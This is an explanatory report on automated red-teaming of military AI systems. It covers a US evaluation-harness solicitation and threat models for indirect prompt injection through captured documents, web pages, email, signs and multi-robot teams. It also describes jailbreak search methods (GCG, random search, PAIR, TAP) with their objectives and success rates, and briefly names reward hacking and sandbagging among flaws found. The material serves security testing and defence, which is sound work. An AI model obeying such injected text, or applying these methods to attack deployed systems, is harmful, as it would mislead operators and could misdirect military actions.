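# Automated red-teaming of military AI systems: how attacks are generated and what the tests can show

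## What automated red-teaming is and why armed forces want it

Automated red-teaming tests an AI system by having software attack it. A program, often itself a language model, writes hostile inputs, sends them to the system and records which ones work. Most of the published work concerns civilian chatbots. Armed forces are interested because their staff now use the same kinds of model for both paperwork and picking targets, and an enemy has strong reason to interfere with them.

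In March 2026, two US government agencies asked industry for an "evaluation harness", software that connects AI models to tests, runs the tests and reports the scores. The agencies were the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies. Automated red-teaming was one of many requirements for the project, which they called MYSTIC DEPOT.

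DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* quotes much of that list. Officials wanted a "rigorous, reproducible, vendor-agnostic assessment of any AI system", so that models from rival companies face the same tests under the same rules. The harness has to run on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on air-gapped machines, which connect to no outside network. It also has to repeatably simulate a failing or jammed communications link, because a model that works well in an office may be of little use over a bad satellite connection. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*, the government also wanted benchmarks (sets of tasks with scoring rules) that resist gaming, because a score is of little value if the vendor knew the tasks in advance and trained the model on them.

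The quoted text has little on red-teaming. The harness must support it, "including the execution of adversarial prompts and attack patterns". Michael Peck, reporting on the project in Military Times, introduced that line by explaining in his own words that the tests would look at whether enemy AI can "hijack or confuse" friendly models. Neither verb appears in the requirement as he and DefenseScoop quote it, but the distinction is useful. Hijacking a system means making it carry out an action that the attacker chose. Confusing it means making its output wrong or useless without steering it to any particular action. A tester can detect a hijack by checking whether the chosen action took place. Detecting confusion is harder because somebody has to know what the right output would have been.

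Peck's gloss includes an enemy with aims, but the requirement, as quoted, lists only prompts and patterns to execute. It has no threat model, the security engineer's term for a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, controls and can try. A vendor could therefore meet the requirement with a static test set, a fixed list of known attacks used on every model. A real opponent would more likely mount an adaptive attack, changing it in response to the system and its defences. Red-teaming tools also differ in how adaptable they are. A study from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, places them on a spectrum from benchmark-style tools, which are convenient, to harness-style tools, which testers can adapt to their own case. The government leaned towards the adaptable end by asking for a harness, but the quoted text does not require a supplier to deliver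 an attacker that learns from its failures.

Some of this vagueness is deliberate. DIU publishes its needs as "areas of interest", which it describes as broader problem statements than a traditional solicitation, written to leave room for solutions it did not foresee. Proposals were due on 24 March. DIU says on its *Work With Us* page that it often makes awards within 60 to 90 days, which would have meant June at the latest. By early December 2026 no award was public, and DIU's page of open solicitations did not name the project. The wording of the notice survives mainly in press reports that quote it.

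### Red teams, language models and agents

In a war game, the red team plays the enemy so that planners can find a plan's flaws before a real opponent does. American planners chose the colour during the Cold War, when the enemy was the Soviet Union. The practice later spread to computer networks. In 1997, in an exercise called Eligible Receiver, a National Security Agency red team broke into Defense Department networks using publicly available tools. A red team testing an AI model also plays the attacker, but it attacks mostly by writing text.

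A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next. Given a prompt, it produces a continuation piece by piece. Further training makes the continuation more like a helpful answer and teaches the model to refuse certain requests. This refusal is a learned tendency rather than a fixed rule, so it holds for some wordings and fails for others. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to do what it was trained to refuse. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the bank Capital One, lists role-playing, ciphers and translation among the known techniques. GPT-4, for instance, complied with harmful requests in languages that are scarce in training data, because its safety training had not covered those languages.

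A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an outsider's instruction. It works because the model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable marker between them. The injection is indirect when the text is in material the model reads, such as a document or web page. Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarise forty captured reports, and the enemy has planted a line in one of them telling the model what to leave out. The analyst has done nothing wrong and may never see the line. Purpura and colleagues use "prompt injection" more loosely, for any malicious instruction disguised as innocent input. It makes more sense for an army to sort attacks by who carries them out, because a soldier misusing a chatbot and a foreign intelligence service planting documents call for different precautions.

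The harm an injection can do depends on what the model is connected to. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as search, email or code, over several steps. Software around the model turns part of its output into commands, runs them and feeds the results back to the model as text. A successful injection can make a chatbot write a bad paragraph, which a careful reader may catch, but it can also make an agent send a message or delete a file before anyone notices.

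### What the US military uses now

In December 2025 the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a general-purpose AI portal for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It began with Google's Gemini, and on 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, a model first developed by xAI (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. The portal's version of ChatGPT is meant for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and was approved after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026), *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. By September the portal had drawn more than two million users in a single week, according to a senior official cited in Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*,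 and it had about half a million "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). The Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform, is used much closer to the fighting. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*), and in October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

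Smaller tools are multiplying alongside these platforms. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that technical staff working beside Transportation Command's operators prototyped dozens of apps during the Iran war. The Army's Project Griffin aims for a collection of agents that take in feeds from the service's network sensors and automatically carry out defensive actions against intruders. In *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026), DefenseScoop quotes an official who asked industry for help in deploying agents securely: "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed". A defensive agent needs the authority to act on the network, and whoever hijacks it acquires some of that authority.

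### The test loop

Automated attackers built on language models share a design, which Purpura and colleagues describe in their survey. An attacker model writes an attack, the target responds, and an evaluator assesses the response. The attacker then receives the assessment and tries again. A complete test adds a scenario for the target to work in and a count at the end.

Suppose the target is an agent that reads a supply unit's email and can order spare parts. The testers build a scenario with a mailbox of ordinary messages, a working order form, and a legitimate user who asks the agent to process the morning's requests. They also give the attacker a goal, such as getting the agent to order parts that nobody needs. The generator writes an email, and the test software puts it in the mailbox. After the agent has processed the requests, the judge checks whether the attack succeeded. Here the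 judge can be a few lines of code that look for the false order in the log. Where success is less clear-cut, as with a misleading summary, the judge may have to be another language model that reads the whole exchange. In an adaptive test, the generator receives the result, then rewrites the email and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. The testers then reset the mailbox and move on to another scenario.

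Automated red-teaming usually produces an attack success rate (ASR), which can be calculated per attempt or per scenario. Suppose a test makes 50 attempts in each of 20 scenarios, and 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The ASR is 3 per cent per attempt, but if those successes fall in 12 different scenarios, it is 60 per cent per scenario. The per-attempt rate is relevant for an enemy who gets one try, and the per-scenario rate for an enemy who can keep trying, for instance by sending more emails. Neither rate measures coverage, the share of known kinds of attack that the generator tried or that worked, because a generator that has found one attack that works may use it a thousand times.

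A low ASR can mean that the target is robust, but it can also mean that the generator was weak, the judge missed successful attacks, or the scenario gave the attacker no realistic way in. A high ASR can also mislead. If the judge counts every reply that begins by agreeing to help as a success, it will include replies that go on to supply nothing useful. The ASR therefore depends on the target, scenario, generator and judge together, and it is informative about the target only when the other three are known to be good.

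### The case for automation

People can do all of this by hand. In one Pentagon exercise, clinicians and analysts attacked medical chatbots themselves. But the work has to be repeated for each new model. The Pentagon's *AI Acceleration Strategy* of January 2026 required the adoption of frontier models, the most capable ones available, within 30 days of their release, and a presidential memorandum in June repeated the deadline. Kane and Chaudhry, who are critical of the pace, point out that such models change constantly, and that the old practice of testing a system once and then deploying it indefinitely no longer makes sense. They add that on 1 May the Pentagon went from one AI vendor to eight on its most highly classified networks without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them. Eight vendors, each releasing several models a year, would keep a human red team permanently occupied.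 Software can rerun the same attacks on each new model overnight, so the results can be compared across models, which is seldom possible when different people attack on different days.

Volume and cost are also reasons to automate. Purpura and colleagues note that human annotation is expensive, which limits the number of test cases, and that crowds of paid attackers tend to submit many variations on one idea. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that expert testing scales badly, is hard to reproduce and leaves most possible prompts unexplored. Its automated system found 47 vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. The researchers rated 21 of them as highly severe and counted 12 attack patterns that nobody had documented before. This is decent evidence that software can find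 new problems in quantity, but weaker evidence about enemy attacks, because the categories searched included reward hacking (scoring well on a task without really doing it) and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), which a model can exhibit with no adversary present.

Automation can also produce enough attacks to train on, which a human team cannot easily do. In adversarial training, developers feed successful attacks back into a model so that it learns to resist them. They can also train the attacker, as with GPT-Red, a model that learned to attack by reinforcement learning. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is investing in the attacking side too, through SABER, a programme for red-teaming battlefield AI.

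None of this shows that the software attacks as well as a person does. Purpura and colleagues cite an experiment in which human panels did far better than the automated methods of the day at attacks spread over several turns of conversation, where each question looks harmless but sets up a later one. Developers have since built automated attackers that work over many turns, so that result may not hold for current tools. Still, a cheap test is not necessarily a demanding one, and a buyer of MYSTIC DEPOT's harness would want to know how demanding its tests are.

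## How hostile input could reach a military AI system

Testers begin with a threat model, because the scenario, the attacks and the judge all depend on the attacker they have in mind. The quoted MYSTIC DEPOT requirement does not include a threat model, so a vendor or buyer would have to decide, among other things, which part of the system's input the attacker can write.

A language model receives a context, *c* = (*s*, *u*, *d*), where *s* is the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions; *u* is the user's request; and *d* is the data the model reads while doing the job, such as documents, search results and tool output. The system's output is *y* = *f*(*c*). In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker cannot change *s* or *u* but writes part of *d*, turning it into *d′*. The system then produces *y′* = *f*(*s*, *u*, *d′*), which the testers compare with *y*.

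Researchers divide the context in slightly different ways. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for injection attacks on agents, treats the agent's earlier actions as a separate part, because the software adds each action and its result to the context. A hostile line that arrives at step three can therefore still influence step ten. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, adds a category of partly trusted material for reference databases and training data. Developers put separators between the parts, but text in *d* can imitate text from *s*.

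Attackers also control different amounts of *d*. In the benchmark from *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can insert text at one place in a document but cannot delete or change anything already there, like an enemy who slips a sentence into someone else's report. In *IterInject* (2026), the attacker replaces the whole content of one source, as an enemy could by forging an entire document.

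### The channels

Foreign documents are the channel most specific to military systems. Companies can tell their staff to keep AI agents away from untrusted sources, but an intelligence service collects the enemy's papers because the enemy wrote them. An enemy who forges a document controls its wording, layout and number of copies, but not whether anyone collects it or what else is in the same batch.

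*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) studies a close civilian parallel, in which a language model summarises a company's security logs for an analyst. An intruder sends traffic to the company's public servers, and some of the text in it ends up in the logs. The intruder wants the summary to omit the attack or play it down. The model has no tools, but a bad summary could still delay the response or mislead the analyst.

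On the open web, an attacker controls everything on its own pages, including text that browsers do not display, but may only be able to leave a comment on other people's sites. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two internet-scanning services, and confirmed about 15,300 injections. Roughly 70 per cent were in parts of the page that people do not see, and 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of the injections. Most appeared to come from site owners trying to deter or detect bots, or to improve their own reputation. When the researchers fed such pages to 13 models, at most 8 per cent of attempts worked, and about 1 per cent or fewer worked when the page kept its original structure. These results are weak evidence about a state attacker, because the search looked for known phrases and would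 have missed anything carefully worded, and few of the people who wrote the injections had much reason to test them against a particular model.

An attacker who sends an email can also forge the earlier messages quoted beneath it. One attack in *LivePI* uses a forged chain to make leaking email summaries look like an already approved procedure. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that a phishing email could cause an agent that monitors a mailbox to download malware. The agencies note that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in defence, but they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

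Drones and ground robots can take in text through their cameras. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used printed signs to attack vision-language models, which read images as well as text. The attacker chooses a sign's wording, colour, font, size and position but does not know exactly what picture the camera will take. Appearance mattered a good deal, since a one-word sign that failed against a driving model in one colour scheme worked in another. After an automated search over wording and appearance, the best attacks succeeded 95.5 per cent of the time against an aerial tracking system and 72.8 per cent against a drone looking for a place to land, both in simulation. Against a real robotic vehicle, they succeeded at least 87 per cent of the time.

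Those figures assume an attacker who knows the system prompt and can practise on the model beforehand. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, gave the attacker no such practice. They placed 20 fixed notes, one at a time, beside some baskets and asked three models to plan how a robot arm should sort fruit. Over 5,670 trials, including controls with a harmless note, the attacks succeeded in 27.0 per cent of attempts on GPT-4o, 29.4 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 per cent on Qwen3-VL-32B, all now old models. Practice probably accounts for some of the gap between the two studies, but the tasks differ too much to attribute all of it to practice.

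Finally, an agent may read messages from other agents. An attacker can then reach it indirectly by controlling something that a trusted agent reads. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent whose outputs other agents have come to trust. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in its workflow can alter contracts and approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took the actions.

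### Injection in a team of robots

*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) measured how an injection spreads through a team of robots in a simulated kitchen. The study used LLaMAR, a planning system in which a language model, here GPT-4o-mini, chooses every robot's next action. The robots had ordinary chores, such as putting food in the fridge. The attacker wanted them to break a mug and an egg or, in a harder four-step version, to put a knife in the microwave and close the door. The attacker could see the kitchen and knew the robots' names but not the prompts. The hostile text arrived either in the task instruction, part of *u*, or among a robot's observations, part of *d*, as though the robot had read a notice on the wall. LLaMAR cannot read signs, so the researchers typed the notice directly into the observations, and they treat their success rates as an upper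 bound.

A single robot was easy to divert. Only 6 of 80 runs ended with the chore done and the attack defeated. The researchers counted 54 runs as achieving the attacker's goal, but this overstates the attacker's success. The count includes 35 of the 50 mug-and-egg runs, but the robots completed on average only 45 per cent of the attacker's actions, so in many of those 35 runs the robot can have broken only one of the two objects. Longer goals were harder to achieve through a notice. With the same three styles of wording, robots completed on average 63 per cent of the mug-and-egg goal and only 15 per cent of the knife goal.

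The researchers then ran two robots, Alice and Bob, and put a false safety notice in Alice's observations only. Bob still carried out at least one of the attacker's actions in each of the five runs. LLaMAR sends both robots' observations to the model in one call and gets both actions back, so the notice could affect Bob too. Bob averaged 2.0 hostile actions per run and Alice 0.6. In three of the five runs the team also finished its chore, so a supervisor who checked only the chore would have seen nothing wrong.

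When the notice went to Bob instead, Alice was unaffected in every run. With three robots, the first one listed in the prompt affected each of the others in three runs out of five, and the last affected neither. The researchers explain this by saying that the model has already produced Alice's action before it processes the text in Bob's observations. This explanation is doubtful as stated, because a language model receives the whole prompt before it writes any of its answer, so the cause of the order effect remains unclear.

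Giving each robot its own call to the model mostly stopped the spread. Bob was unaffected in all five runs, though Alice still obeyed the notice in its own observations. A more carefully tailored text also reached Bob through the team's shared memory, and in one run of five Bob broke the egg. The shared set-up had affected Bob in five runs out of five the first time and three out of five when the researchers repeated it, so the percentages are very imprecise, and they come from one small model in one kitchen. The lesson for a threat model is that an attacker who can write to one agent can write to every agent that shares its context, so testers have to trace where the text goes.

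### What the attacker knows

Most published attacks assume that the attacker can learn from the target. In 28 of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues surveyed, the attacker has black-box access, usually with some view of the outputs or scores, and in the other 9 the attacker has white-box access to the model's internals. The attacker in *IterInject* cannot see the system prompt or the user's request but may watch what the agent visibly does. An enemy outside an air-gapped network has none of this access and cannot query the system or read its replies. The attacker in *TopicAttack* (2025) is closer to that position, knowing the document that will carry the injection but nothing about the application or the request.

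An air gap gives less protection when the model behind it is open-weight, meaning its developer has released the parameters for anyone to download. Such models are now moving onto closed networks. NVIDIA announced in *Open Models, Closed Environments* that Palantir will bring NVIDIA's open Nemotron models into air-gapped systems at US agencies. Martin (2026) reports in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that the Pentagon's 1 May agreements for its classified networks included ones with NVIDIA and Reflection, a startup that makes open models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called open source "a new effort here" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

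An enemy with a copy of the model can rehearse an attack thousands of times, with white-box access, and plant only the text that worked best. The copy lacks the real *s* and *u*, the real tools, and any further training the army has given the model. The enemy can partly make up for this by rehearsing against many guesses at what is missing and keeping a text that works for most of them. Burbano and colleagues did much the same with signs, choosing one design that worked across many images because the attacker could not predict the exact image.

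Rehearsal matters more to an enemy than to a researcher because a failed attempt in the field can reveal the attack, while testers in a laboratory can reset the scenario and try again. An analyst who spots a line addressed to a machine in a captured report learns that the enemy expects a machine to read it. The analyst can warn other units, which may stop trusting the whole batch of reports. The risk is smaller if the attacker can remove the message quickly, as in *CHAI*, where the attacker can put it on a removable display and erase it afterwards. The threat model should therefore specify how many tries the attacker gets and whether the attacker learns anything between them.

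### Hijacking, confusing and their success criteria

For a hijack, the testers name an action *a\** before the test. The attack succeeds if *a\** appears in the log of the attacked run but not in the log of a clean run. For confusion, they need a set *V* of acceptable outputs, and the attack succeeds if the clean output *y* is in *V* and the attacked output *y′* is not. Testers need the clean run because models also fail without an attack. In the kitchen study, a single robot with no attacker finished the fridge task in 7 of 10 runs and a slicing task in 2 of 10.

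An attack meant to hijack a robot may only confuse it. One of the kitchen texts claimed that the fridge was leaking and told the robot to put the food in the bin. In 9 runs out of 10, the robot put the food in neither place and left it where it was. That is a failure for an attacker who wanted the food in the bin, but a success for one who only wanted to stop the work. A success rate therefore means little unless the threat model defines the attacker's goal.

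Testers can make confusion easier to score by choosing a particular error in advance. Gong and colleagues did so with attacks that keep most of a correct answer and change one detail, such as the starting time in an announcement. They tried three attacks per task on seven models and did not count errors that a model also made without an injection. On language tasks, the success rate of these attacks was 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points higher than that of attacks demanding a fixed, unrelated output. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection, the unrelated demands worked on 3.2 per cent of tasks and the small errors on 36.7 per cent. One wrong grid reference in an intelligence summary is an error of this kind, and testing only with blatant commands would give little warning of it.

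One way to limit hijacking is to let the model choose only from a list. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) tested this on Jev, a commercial model that returns a choice from a list, with a probability for each option, and writes no text. They built 510 cases by combining 30 attacker goals with 17 user tasks. In the main experiments, Jev had three options, one of which was the attacker's. The attacker could change only the hostile text in the latest tool result.

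The text raised the probability of the attacker's option by 0.043 on average, but Jev chose that option in only 9 cases, or 1.8 per cent. Adding a familiar order to ignore all previous instructions weakened the attack and reduced successes to zero. The researchers then gave a program access to the probabilities and had it try 24 rewrites per case. The average best probability for the attacker's option rose from 0.043 to 0.084. A final text counted as a success if Jev chose the attacker's option in at least three of five new calls, and by that rule successes rose from 9 cases to 18, or 3.5 per cent.

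So hostile text still influenced the decision despite the list, but seldom changed it. In 14 of the 18 successes, the attacker's goal was to have emergency services dispatched. In the other four, the attacker had written most of the tool result. Where Jev began with a clear preference for the safe option and the hostile text was only part of a longer result, the attack succeeded in 1 case in 468. That is mildly encouraging for a system that reads one forged paper among many genuine ones. However, the program searched only 72 fixed combinations of prefix, suffix and repetition, with no language model to generate new wording, and a stronger generator might do better.

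### The system's own users

The attacker so far has been an outsider, but a system's own users can also be hostile. As *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) points out, a hostile user works through the ordinary interface, and so writes *u* rather than *d* in the notation used here. On a portal as busy as GenAI.mil, some users will surely try jailbreaks. They can make repeated attempts and read every reply, but they have accounts, their activity is logged under their names, and they answer to superiors.

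The judge also has to look for different things. For a jailbreak, it checks whether the model failed to refuse. An injection can succeed through an ordinary action that the user never asked for, such as sending an email, so a model that refuses every jailbreak may still be easy to inject.

Some attackers fall between the two groups. An outsider who tampers with a task queue writes part of *u* without being a user. The kitchen researchers explain their attacks on the task instruction this way. Allies can also be a risk. *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (2025) considers armed forces that train a shared model without pooling their data. It describes four ways a participant could abuse the arrangement, including extracting a partner's secrets and feeding the others false information. The paper does not test these scenarios in experiments,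 but a coalition that shared a model would need a threat model that covers its own members.

### An invented example

The following case is invented, but the kind of system is realistic. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American military programmes that use language models, including one that hosts Claude on a classified cloud to support intelligence summaries.

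An army captures forty documents from an abandoned headquarters. An agent summarises them and drafts collection requests, each for a drone or satellite to look at a particular place. An officer approves or rejects each draft. The system prompt *s* tells the agent to list enemy positions and to draft a collection request wherever the documents leave a position in doubt. The request *u* asks it to process the day's batch, and *d* is the forty documents.

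The enemy wants to protect a fuel depot that two of the genuine documents mention. It could aim for a hijack, in which the agent drafts a request to watch an empty quarry and so draws drones away from the depot. It could also aim for confusion, in which the summary leaves the depot out. Either way, the channel is one forged supply report among the forty documents. The enemy wrote the whole report but cannot alter the other thirty-nine documents after their capture.

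The enemy does not know *s* or *u*. It has guessed which open-weight model the agent uses and has rehearsed on a copy. Unlike most civilian attackers, it can rehearse with nearly the whole of *d*, because the genuine papers are its own. It sees no output after planting the report, although a drone over the quarry would be a strong hint that the attack had worked. It limits itself to three tries, with one forged report in each of three batches, because it expects analysts to start looking for forgeries after that.

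The testers run each batch several times with the forged report and several times with a harmless one. The hijack succeeds if the quarry's coordinates appear in a draft request only when the forged report is present. The confusion attack succeeds if the depot appears in summaries produced with the harmless report but is missing from those produced with the forged one. Giving the attacker a hundred tries and access to every summary would probably raise the success rate, but the test would then simulate a spy in the analysts' office rather than an enemy who left some papers behind.

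## Generating attacks by search

Many automated generators use search to write the attacks that testers plant, such as a forged supply report. A program starts with some text, changes it, checks whether the change brought the attack closer to its goal, and keeps the changes that helped. This requires only a way to make changes and a source of feedback, so it works without a specially trained attacker.

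An enemy outside a closed military network struggles most to get feedback on its attacks, so it has to search on a substitute, either a copy of an open-weight model or a different model it hopes is similar.

### Libraries of known attacks

The simplest generator is a static test set, which involves no searching. The program inserts the tester's goal into each attack on a fixed list, sends them all and stops. NVIDIA's scanner garak has modules for dozens of kinds of attack, and Microsoft's PyRIT can also pass each prompt through converters that translate or encode it. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe the library built by their company, Dreadnode, which has more than 45 attacks and 450 ways of rewording or disguising a prompt. Even with only one rewording or disguise per attack, there are over 20,000 combinations, so testers have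 to choose among them, and Dreadnode offers an agent that does this. Such libraries now include search methods too, so a test that uses a library is not necessarily static.

The result of a static test depends heavily on how well its fixed list of attacks suits the model. In *AutoRedTeamer*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried one expert's all-purpose jailbreak on four models. It worked on 91 per cent of harmful requests to Mixtral-8x7B and 14 per cent of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A low attack success rate can also be misleading. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found that many defences that did well on a static set failed when the attacker changed the attacks slightly.

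An enemy can use a library of attacks without access to the system, since many of the attacks are public and it can plant one without seeing a reply. A static test therefore gives a fair picture of the threat from an enemy that has not prepared, but shows little about the threat from one that has rehearsed.

### Token-level search

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Token-level search changes an attack one token at a time. The best-known method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced it as a jailbreak in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They left the harmful request unchanged and searched for a 20-token suffix that would make the model comply.

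Compliance is hard to write as a formula, so GCG aims at something simpler. It tries to make the reply open by agreeing and restating the request, because a model that has begun this way usually carries on. Let *x* be the whole input, including the suffix, and let *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ be the tokens of the desired opening. The search minimises the loss

*L*(*x*) = −log *p*(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ | *x*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to that opening after reading *x*. Only the suffix may change. A low loss means that the model is likely to start by agreeing.

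There are hundreds of thousands of possible single swaps, because any of the suffix's 20 tokens could become any other token in the model's vocabulary. GCG narrows these down with the gradient, a calculation on the model's weights that estimates how much each replacement would lower the loss. It shortlists 256 replacements for each position, picks 512 swaps at random from the shortlists, computes the true loss for each, and keeps the best. Zou and colleagues ran 500 rounds, or 256,000 trial inputs. To get one suffix that worked for many requests, they added up the losses over several requests and models, and added a new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones.

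Zou and colleagues (2023) used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) to search for suffixes that make a model comply with harmful requests. With a separate search for each request, they got Vicuna-7B to comply with 99 of 100 requests and Llama-2-7B-Chat with 56. Both are small open models. They also tried suffixes from open models on commercial models whose weights they did not have. At least one suffix worked for 86.6 per cent of requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9 per cent on GPT-4 and 2.1 per cent on Claude 2. In *Tree of Attacks*, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) tried 50 GCG attacks that had worked on Vicuna on a later GPT-4, and none succeeded. They suggest that developers had protected their models against GCG and that meaningless strings transfer poorly.

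An attacker can search without gradients if the model's output probabilities are available. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) put a handwritten template around the request and added a 25-token suffix. Their program changed a few neighbouring tokens at random and kept the change if it made the model more likely to begin its reply with an agreeing word, for up to 10,000 rounds. On Llama-2-Chat-7B, the template alone succeeded on none of 50 requests. Adding the random search raised this to half, and starting the harder searches from suffixes that had worked on easier requests raised it to all 50. GPT-4o's interface showed probabilities at the time, and the method succeeded on all 50 requests there too. The Claude models did not show probabilities, so the researchers had to use other attacks, such as writing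 the start of the model's reply themselves.

All of these are jailbreaks, but the same approach works for injection. Shi and colleagues set out the objective for an attacker who plants a text *z* and does not know what the user will ask or what private data the agent will hold. The attacker invents *N* examples of each and minimises the average loss

*L*(*z*) = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *p*(*a\** | *uᵢ*, *dᵢ*, *z*)

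where *a\** is the tool call the attacker wants, and *uᵢ* and *dᵢ* are the invented request and data. They call this grey-box access, because it needs probabilities or some way to approximate them. With black-box access the attacker can only count how many of the *N* examples failed. That is much poorer feedback, since a near miss and a hopeless attempt both count as failures.

An enemy could get gradients and probabilities only from a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. With that copy, the enemy could use the formula from Shi and colleagues as a precise way to rehearse against many guesses. However, Zou and colleagues found that success on other models rose during the first half of a run and then fell, as the suffix became too closely fitted to the models used in the search. A suffix fitted to a public copy could also fail on a version that the army has trained further. Mehrotra and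 colleagues point out that software which flags improbable text can catch gibberish suffixes, and an analyst reading a captured supply report might notice them too. Attackers that write readable text have largely replaced token-level search for black-box testing, but token-level search is still useful to a tester who has the weights and wants to know how badly a model can fail.

### Attacker models that rewrite their prompts

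*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, a method that uses a second language model to do the rewriting and needs only the target's replies. This attacker model receives a goal and advice on one of three approaches: logical argument, appeal to authority or role-play. PAIR then runs the usual test loop until the first success or the last permitted attempt. The target has no memory of earlier attempts, but the attacker model sees them all and notes what to improve before it writes again.

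The researchers ran 30 of these conversations in parallel, with at most three prompts in each, because they had found that many short conversations worked better than a few long ones. This limited the search to 90 queries, compared with 256,000 for GCG. PAIR succeeded on 48 per cent of 100 requests with GPT-4, averaging about 24 queries per success, but on only 4 per cent with Llama-2 and none with Claude 2.

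Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), from Mehrotra and colleagues, turns each conversation into a branching tree. In every round, the attacker model writes four variations of each remaining prompt. Before any reach the target, an evaluator model discards those that have strayed from the original request. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores the answers from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search. Otherwise, the ten highest-scoring prompts go into the next round, for up to ten rounds.

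Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84 per cent of 50 requests with an average of 22.5 queries to the target, while PAIR succeeded on 44 per cent with 47.1. Mehrotra and colleagues then tested TAP with one part removed at a time. Without branching, success fell to 48 per cent, even though they repeated the search 40 times for each request to make up for its smaller size. Without the check for off-topic prompts, success fell to 72 per cent and the number of queries more than doubled. The researchers explain that success fell because off-topic prompts can fill all ten places in the search and push out the useful ones.

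TAP makes few queries to the target but many model calls in total. Zhou and colleagues counted calls to all models and found that TAP used 762 per request on Llama-3.1-70B, while PAIR used 26. Both methods succeeded on 60 per cent of requests. An enemy who risks exposure with each query to the target would accept the extra calls, but a tester with unrestricted access to the target has less reason to.

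A related method improves the instructions given to the attack generator rather than individual attacks. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 384 attacks and ran each 50 times, because a model may refuse a prompt once and obey it the next time. They picked pairs of attacks with similar wording but very different success rates, showed them to a language model, and asked it to write extra guidance for the generator. The new attacks succeeded more often. For an enemy with three tries, the repeated runs may be more useful than the guidance, since they show which attacks work reliably and which succeeded once by chance.

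PAIR and TAP use the target's replies to refine their attacks, so an enemy who cannot see those replies would have to run them on another model. If the enemy chooses the wrong model, the attacks may fail on the real target. Mehrotra and colleagues took 42 TAP attacks that worked on GPT-4 Turbo and found that 34 also worked on GPT-4o, 6 on Claude 3 Opus and none on Llama-2-7B. However, the attacks read as ordinary language, which makes them easier to hide in a document than a GCG suffix.

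Both methods are now used mainly as parts of larger systems. Shi and colleagues included TAP in their tests of Gemini, and Dheekonda and colleagues combined it with disguises to reach a success rate of about 85 per cent on Meta's Llama Scout. Newer attackers outperform both methods against agents. The leading publicly available ones are PIMiner, which builds up a library of strategies; AutoDojo, which has a language model improve injections over many rounds; and Climbing the Hill, which trains its attacker by reinforcement learning.

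### Archives with an attack for every cell

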